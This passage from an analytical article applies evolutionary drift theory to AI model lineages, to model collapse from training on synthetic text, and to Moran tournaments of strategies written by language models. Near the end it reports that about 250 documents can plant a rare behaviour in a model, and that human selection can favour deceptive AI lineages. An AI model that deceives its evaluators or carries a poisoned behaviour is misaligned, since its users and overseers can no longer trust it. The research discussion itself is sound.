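| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Meta 11% | About 2 |
| All downloads up to March 2026 | Qwen 46%, Meta's Llama 23% | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek 31%, Xiaomi 27% | 3.8 to 5.9 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. The ranges cover every way to divide the remainder among developers no larger than the second.

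Counting uploaders instead gives a much larger number. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten leading uploaders had 53 per cent of downloads and the largest had 16 per cent. The effective number of uploaders was between 18 and 22. But many uploaders compress or repackage someone else's model, so the number of independent origins is lower. The study also finds that concentration fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025.

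None of these figures measures use directly. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once and run it on a large scale, while automated software tests download small models repeatedly. The figures also exclude the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which include the strongest systems.

### Why the effective number of lineages is not Ne

The effective number of lineages measures how users are shared among lineages at one moment, whereas the effective population size, Ne, measures how fast chance changes those shares. If a million users are split evenly between two lineages and switch independently, the effective number of lineages is 2 but Ne is around a million. If a single decision can move all the users, Ne may be close to 1 even though the shares are the same.

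Past changes in shares could reveal Ne only if selection did not cause them. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The expected share of a neutral lineage stays constant, so the chance that a lineage named in advance ever climbs from 1 to 69 per cent is at most 1 in 69. This figure overstates the evidence against drift, because Qwen was singled out only because its share rose. Among a hundred neutral lineages with 1 per cent each, about one would eventually reach 69 per cent by drift.

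The speed of the rise is more informative. In a Wright–Fisher population, a neutral lineage that makes this climb takes about 0.95Ne generations on average. If developers reconsider their choice every month, a neutral climb in 25 months suggests an Ne of about 26. Either very few independent decisions mattered, or Qwen had an advantage. An advantage is more plausible, since Alibaba released many models in a wide range of sizes, but the shares alone do not rule out the first explanation. A more reliable estimate of Ne would need lineages of equal quality, such as one model that a platform offers under several names.

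### Drift in the training sample

Drift also occurs when developers train models on text that earlier models produced. Here the individuals are the samples in the training set, and the variants are words, facts or skills.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, derives this drift exactly for a model that only learns word frequencies. In each generation, M new words drawn from the current model replace a fraction α of the public text. If a rare word has share x, its next share is

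x′ = (1 − α)x + αK/M

where K, the number of times the word appears in the new batch, is binomial with M draws and probability x. The expected share does not change, and its variance is α²x(1 − x)/M. With α = 1 this is the Wright–Fisher process for a population of M words.

Replacing a tenth of the text at a time gives a tenth of the variance per step. The share within the smaller batch has ten times the variance, but the batch has a tenth of the weight in the total, and variance scales with the square of the weight. Ten such steps replace as much text as one full replacement and cause about the same drift.

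A word with frequency x is missing from a new batch of M words with probability (1 − x)^M. For a word with a frequency of one in 10,000, this probability is 0.37 in a batch of 10,000 words and 0.007 in a batch of 50,000. Under full replacement, a word missing from one batch never returns unless the model gives some probability to words absent from its training data.

Fresh human text works like immigration. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, considers a model that learns from n samples of its parent's output and m verified real samples in every generation. Let H be the chance that two samples differ, and H* its value in the real data. Diversity settles at

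H = H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

If m is much smaller than n, this is approximately H* × 2m/(2m + 1), and n has dropped out. The reason becomes clear if one traces two samples back through the generations:

1. In each generation, the chance that both come from the same earlier sample is about 1/n.
2. The chance that one of them is a real sample is about 2m/n.
3. The second event therefore happens first with probability 2m/(2m + 1), and the two samples then differ with probability H*. If the first event happens first, they are the same.

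The amount of diversity preserved depends on the number of real samples in each generation rather than their share of the training data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95 per cent, whether the model also learns from 200 synthetic samples or a million.

This reassuring result concerns overall diversity, to which rare items contribute little. An item with frequency p appears among m real samples with a probability of about 1 − e^(−mp). If its frequency is one in 10,000, ten real samples per generation include it about once in a thousand generations. Even 10,000 real samples include it 63 per cent of the time, and it can still be lost when the next model samples from the mixture. In Gilestro's simulation of 1,000 items in ten topics, concentrating the real data on one topic saved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the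 same amount over all topics saved 7 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful data. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can install a rare behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trains on twenty times as much text as the smallest.

Trained networks follow the theory only roughly. Gilestro's text-like sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. When trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. About 10 per cent real data preserved all thirty, whereas 5 per cent was enough in the simulated model. These tests confirm that real data slow the loss, but they do not precisely test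 2m/(2m + 1).

Le (2026) offers a sharper quantitative test in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, published in November. Le trained lineages of simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on books by Darwin and Melville. Every generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks, and a calculation based on drift alone predicted how many of the rarer words would survive. After twelve generations of the Darwin lineages, the results were:

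| Fresh human text per generation | Rare words kept | Predicted by drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 49% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% |

Le did not fit any parameters to these results. But the training sets were all the same size, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of fresh words from the effect of their share of the training set.

OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, kept more of its rare words than drift predicted. After ten generations of training only on its own output, it still had 59 per cent of them, compared with a predicted 33 per cent. Each generation started again from the original pretrained weights, which probably restored lost words. A character-level network that started from scratch each generation kept fewer rare words than predicted. It misspelled most of them and kept only 4 per cent after six generations.

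Selection of text can outweigh drift, either speeding the loss of rare words or slowing it. When Le kept only the half of the output that a model trained on human text rated most likely, 2 per cent of the rare words survived in the Darwin lineages, compared with 20 per cent when Le kept a random half. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56 per cent, though the resulting models predicted human text worse. Riis shows mathematically that complex structure disappears if people publish whatever models typically produce, but can persist if they select for correctness or quality.

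In a very large training set, drift mainly eliminates items that are already extremely rare. If an item occurs 1,000 times in a trillion words, its frequency after one round of random copying has a standard deviation of about 3 per cent of its original value. An item that occurs only once has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in that round.

### Moran tournaments with language models

Some researchers have run the Moran process on strategies that language models write. Willis and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied it to two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6:

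1. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a language model turned them into computer code.
2. Every agent in a population of 12 had one of the three attitudes. For each match, it used a random strategy of that attitude.
3. The agents played matches of 1,000 rounds, and a Moran process based on the payoffs ran until one attitude took over.
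4. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this 500 times for each combination of model, prompt and starting population. In some conditions, 10 per cent of moves were randomly reversed.

Under pure drift, the probability that an attitude reaches fixation equals its starting share. This benchmark is labelled "drift share" in the table because "neutral" here refers only to one of the attitudes. With 500 runs, the standard error is about two percentage points.

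| Model and prompt | Random reversals | Wins: aggressive / cooperative / neutral | Drift shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct prompt | No | 2 / 49 / 49 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, self-revised | No | 4 / 70 / 26 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-revised | No | 27 / 40 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct prompt | Yes | 31 / 35 / 34 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, self-revised | Yes | 66 / 18 / 16 | 67 / 17 / 17 |
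| Gemini 2.5 Flash, game disguised as a story | Yes | 77 / 9 / 14 | 67 / 17 / 17 |

Aggressive agents won 77 per cent of the runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they started with two thirds of the population. Drift alone would have let them win about two thirds of the runs, so selection added only about ten percentage points. In the results of Willis and colleagues, aggressive strategies by ChatGPT-4o started with a 67 per cent share and won 66 per cent of runs, which is about what drift would produce.

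The evidence against aggressive strategies is solid in balanced populations without random reversals. For all four models and all three prompts, these strategies won less often than neutral drift would predict, and in many cases they almost never won.

The evidence that cooperative strategies beat neutral ones is much weaker. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperation was the most common winner in ten of twelve cases, but its lead over the neutral attitude clearly exceeds two standard errors in only three. In most of the others, cooperative and neutral agents cooperate with each other in nearly every round and both earn about 3, so once the aggressive agents are gone, mostly drift determines which of the two remains. With Claude's direct prompt, the neutral attitude came first by 4 runs out of 500, while chance alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 22 runs.

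The same near-ties affect an August follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), which tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu and used one fixed model to turn all strategies into code. Cooperation came first in six of twelve cases, but in nine when a different model did the conversion. The share of runs that aggressive agents won is more informative. With the direct prompt, it ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of the six differences between pairs of laboratories were statistically significant.

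The experimenters chose the population size of 12 rather than measuring it in a real population, and this choice matters a great deal. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's self-revised strategies, cooperative agents earned about 8 per cent more than aggressive ones, averaged equally over the three kinds of opponent. If this advantage were constant and neutral agents shared it, aggressive agents would win 24 per cent of the time under the Moran formula, close to the 27 per cent in the experiment. In a population of 120 with the same starting shares, they would win 0.2 per cent of the time. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that later work by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different copying process, found worse social outcomes with newer models. It is unclear whether population size or the copying process explains the difference.

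The tournaments also do not predict which company's model would displace another, because all agents in a population use strategies from the same model. The language models also take no part after writing the strategies.

### Change by design

The main objection to applying evolutionary models to AI is that developers do not wait for random mutations. They look for improvements, copy one another's ideas and discard failures before release. The family trees of models on Hugging Face support the premise that changes are not random. Laufer and colleagues find that models change quickly and in consistent directions from parent to offspring. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more, on average, than either resembles the parent, which would be odd if the changes were random and independent.

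In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models each possible program as a point on an infinite tree. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities. Humans control only the fitness function, which determines how much computing power each program's descendants receive. A program never returns to an earlier design.

Long-run success then depends on a lineage exponent instead of immediate fitness. This exponent is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After three rounds, the first lineage has grown by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 2.25, and the second lineage's lead keeps growing after that.

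Average fitness does not always rise in this model and can fall towards zero. Harris proves that it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has the same positive chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

Harris's model has no drift because its shares follow deterministic equations, as in the replicator equation. A design that appears with probability 0.001 therefore always makes up 0.1 per cent of its parent's offspring, and if its lineage exponent is high enough, it is certain to take over. In a population of six programs that each produce one successor per generation, the same design has only a 45 per cent chance of appearing within 100 generations. If it does appear, it starts as one lineage among six and can still die out by chance.

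Drift therefore still occurs when changes are designed, because it comes from chance in which variants get copied, whatever their origin. The fixation formula takes a variant and its advantage as given. Designed change is a bigger problem for other parts of the theory. The assumption of equal mutation rates is doubtful for designed variants. The rare-mutation method also requires each takeover to finish before the next variant appears, but interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. And if several companies adopt the same technique, a trait can reach every model without any lineage taking over.

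Design also shapes only the traits that developers test for. In Hintze's experiments, when selection acted on only part of the genome, that part adapted and the rest drifted.

Harris warns that when humans judge the programs, selection favours both real usefulness and successful deception if both raise fitness. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead. How strongly selection favours deception depends on who chooses the programs. Suppose deceiving people gives a lineage a 1 per cent advantage. In a market of a million independent users, the lineage is almost certain to take over from a one-sixth share. If it is one of six lineages that companies replace as a whole, its chance is only 0.171. An objective test that removes the advantage would lower both probabilities to 0.167, which is a large improvement in the first case but almost none in the second, where a deceptive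 lineage could take over by drift.
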